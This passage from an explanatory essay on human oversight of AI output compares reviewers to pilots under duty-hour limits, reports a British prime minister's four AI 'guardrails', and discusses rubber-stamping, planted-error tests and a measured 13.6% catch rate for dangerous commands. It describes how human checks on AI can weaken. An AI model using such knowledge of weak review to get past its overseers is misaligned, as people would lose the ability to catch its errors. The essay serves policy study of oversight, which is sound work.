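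Doctorow's standard is whether workers have a choice, and by that standard, that agreement keeps writers from becoming reverse centaurs. A claims handler would benefit more from a clause about pace, such as a right to spend 20 minutes on any refusal without missing her target. Workers' and customers' interests overlap here, but they aren't the same. A union may want to keep reviewers in jobs where their overrides make the results worse, and claimants take no part in the negotiations.

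### Pilots' hours and confidential reports

Aviation regulators have long accepted that telling people to stay alert is not enough. Under US rules in force since 2014, an airline pilot in a two-person crew may fly at most eight or nine hours, depending on when her duty starts, and must have at least ten hours of rest beforehand. The airline may not assign a longer duty and the pilot may not accept one, so she doesn't have to choose between her employer's schedule and her own judgement of whether she is fit to fly.

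Confidential reporting deals with problems that rule-makers did not foresee. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the US system for aviation and removes names before sharing reports. The regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime. A similar system for AI reviewers could collect reports of quotas that leave no time to read, or of screens that hide the evidence.

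The comparison with pilots is inexact in several ways. Hours are a fair measure of a pilot's fatigue, but the claims handler works an ordinary eight-hour day and has too many files to review in it. Air traffic control is a closer match, because flights wait on the ground when part of the sky is expected to become too busy. Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss, but a reviewer who approves a defect without noticing it has nothing to report. Organisations would have to plant errors to find out what reviewers miss.

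A pilot shares her passengers' danger and an airline loses heavily from a crash, while an insurer may gain from a wrong refusal. Airlines also have a specialised regulator that licenses the crew and the aircraft. People who review AI output work in thousands of unrelated businesses, with models that change every few months, so a limit based on one model may be wrong for the next.

### Britain's call for human control

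On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that people must always keep control of AI. He wants countries to agree on four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the first, AI systems should follow people's wishes, and people should be able to notice when one "is going wrong" and intervene. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Britain hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and its AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before then.

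*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister quotes a letter from the institute. In it, the institute warns, with considerable uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham was mainly concerned with companies that use AI to build their next models, but oversight could also fall behind through rubber-stamping. A House of Lords Library briefing describes "passive loss of control", in which people stop exercising appropriate oversight.

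In the transcript, Burnham calls for control "at every level", but a standard based on "Humans must remain in control" could mean very different things in practice. It could require someone to spend ten minutes on each of the roughly 30,000 daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository, which would take about 625 full-time reviewers and slow development drastically. It could accept a single click per change, which would be rubber-stamping. Or it could let machines do most of the reviewing, while people recheck a random sample and test the machines with planted errors.

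To rule out rubber-stamping, the standard would first have to define what counts as "going wrong" and how soon a reviewer must notice it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each harder than the last: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the AI could alone. A reviewer who can take over from a failed system may still be unable to detect its errors. The standard would also have to limit each reviewer's workload, guarantee access to evidence other than the AI's own account, and protect anyone who halts the work from punishment for the delay.

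Outside experts would then need to measure how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day and publish the result. The guardrail on independent checks could cover this, but companies may resist. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

Britain could start with its existing version of the GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the article does not define "meaningful". A definition based on measured performance would need a pass mark. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their permission requests, and the government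 would have to decide whether a company whose reviewers do no better may still say that a person is in control.
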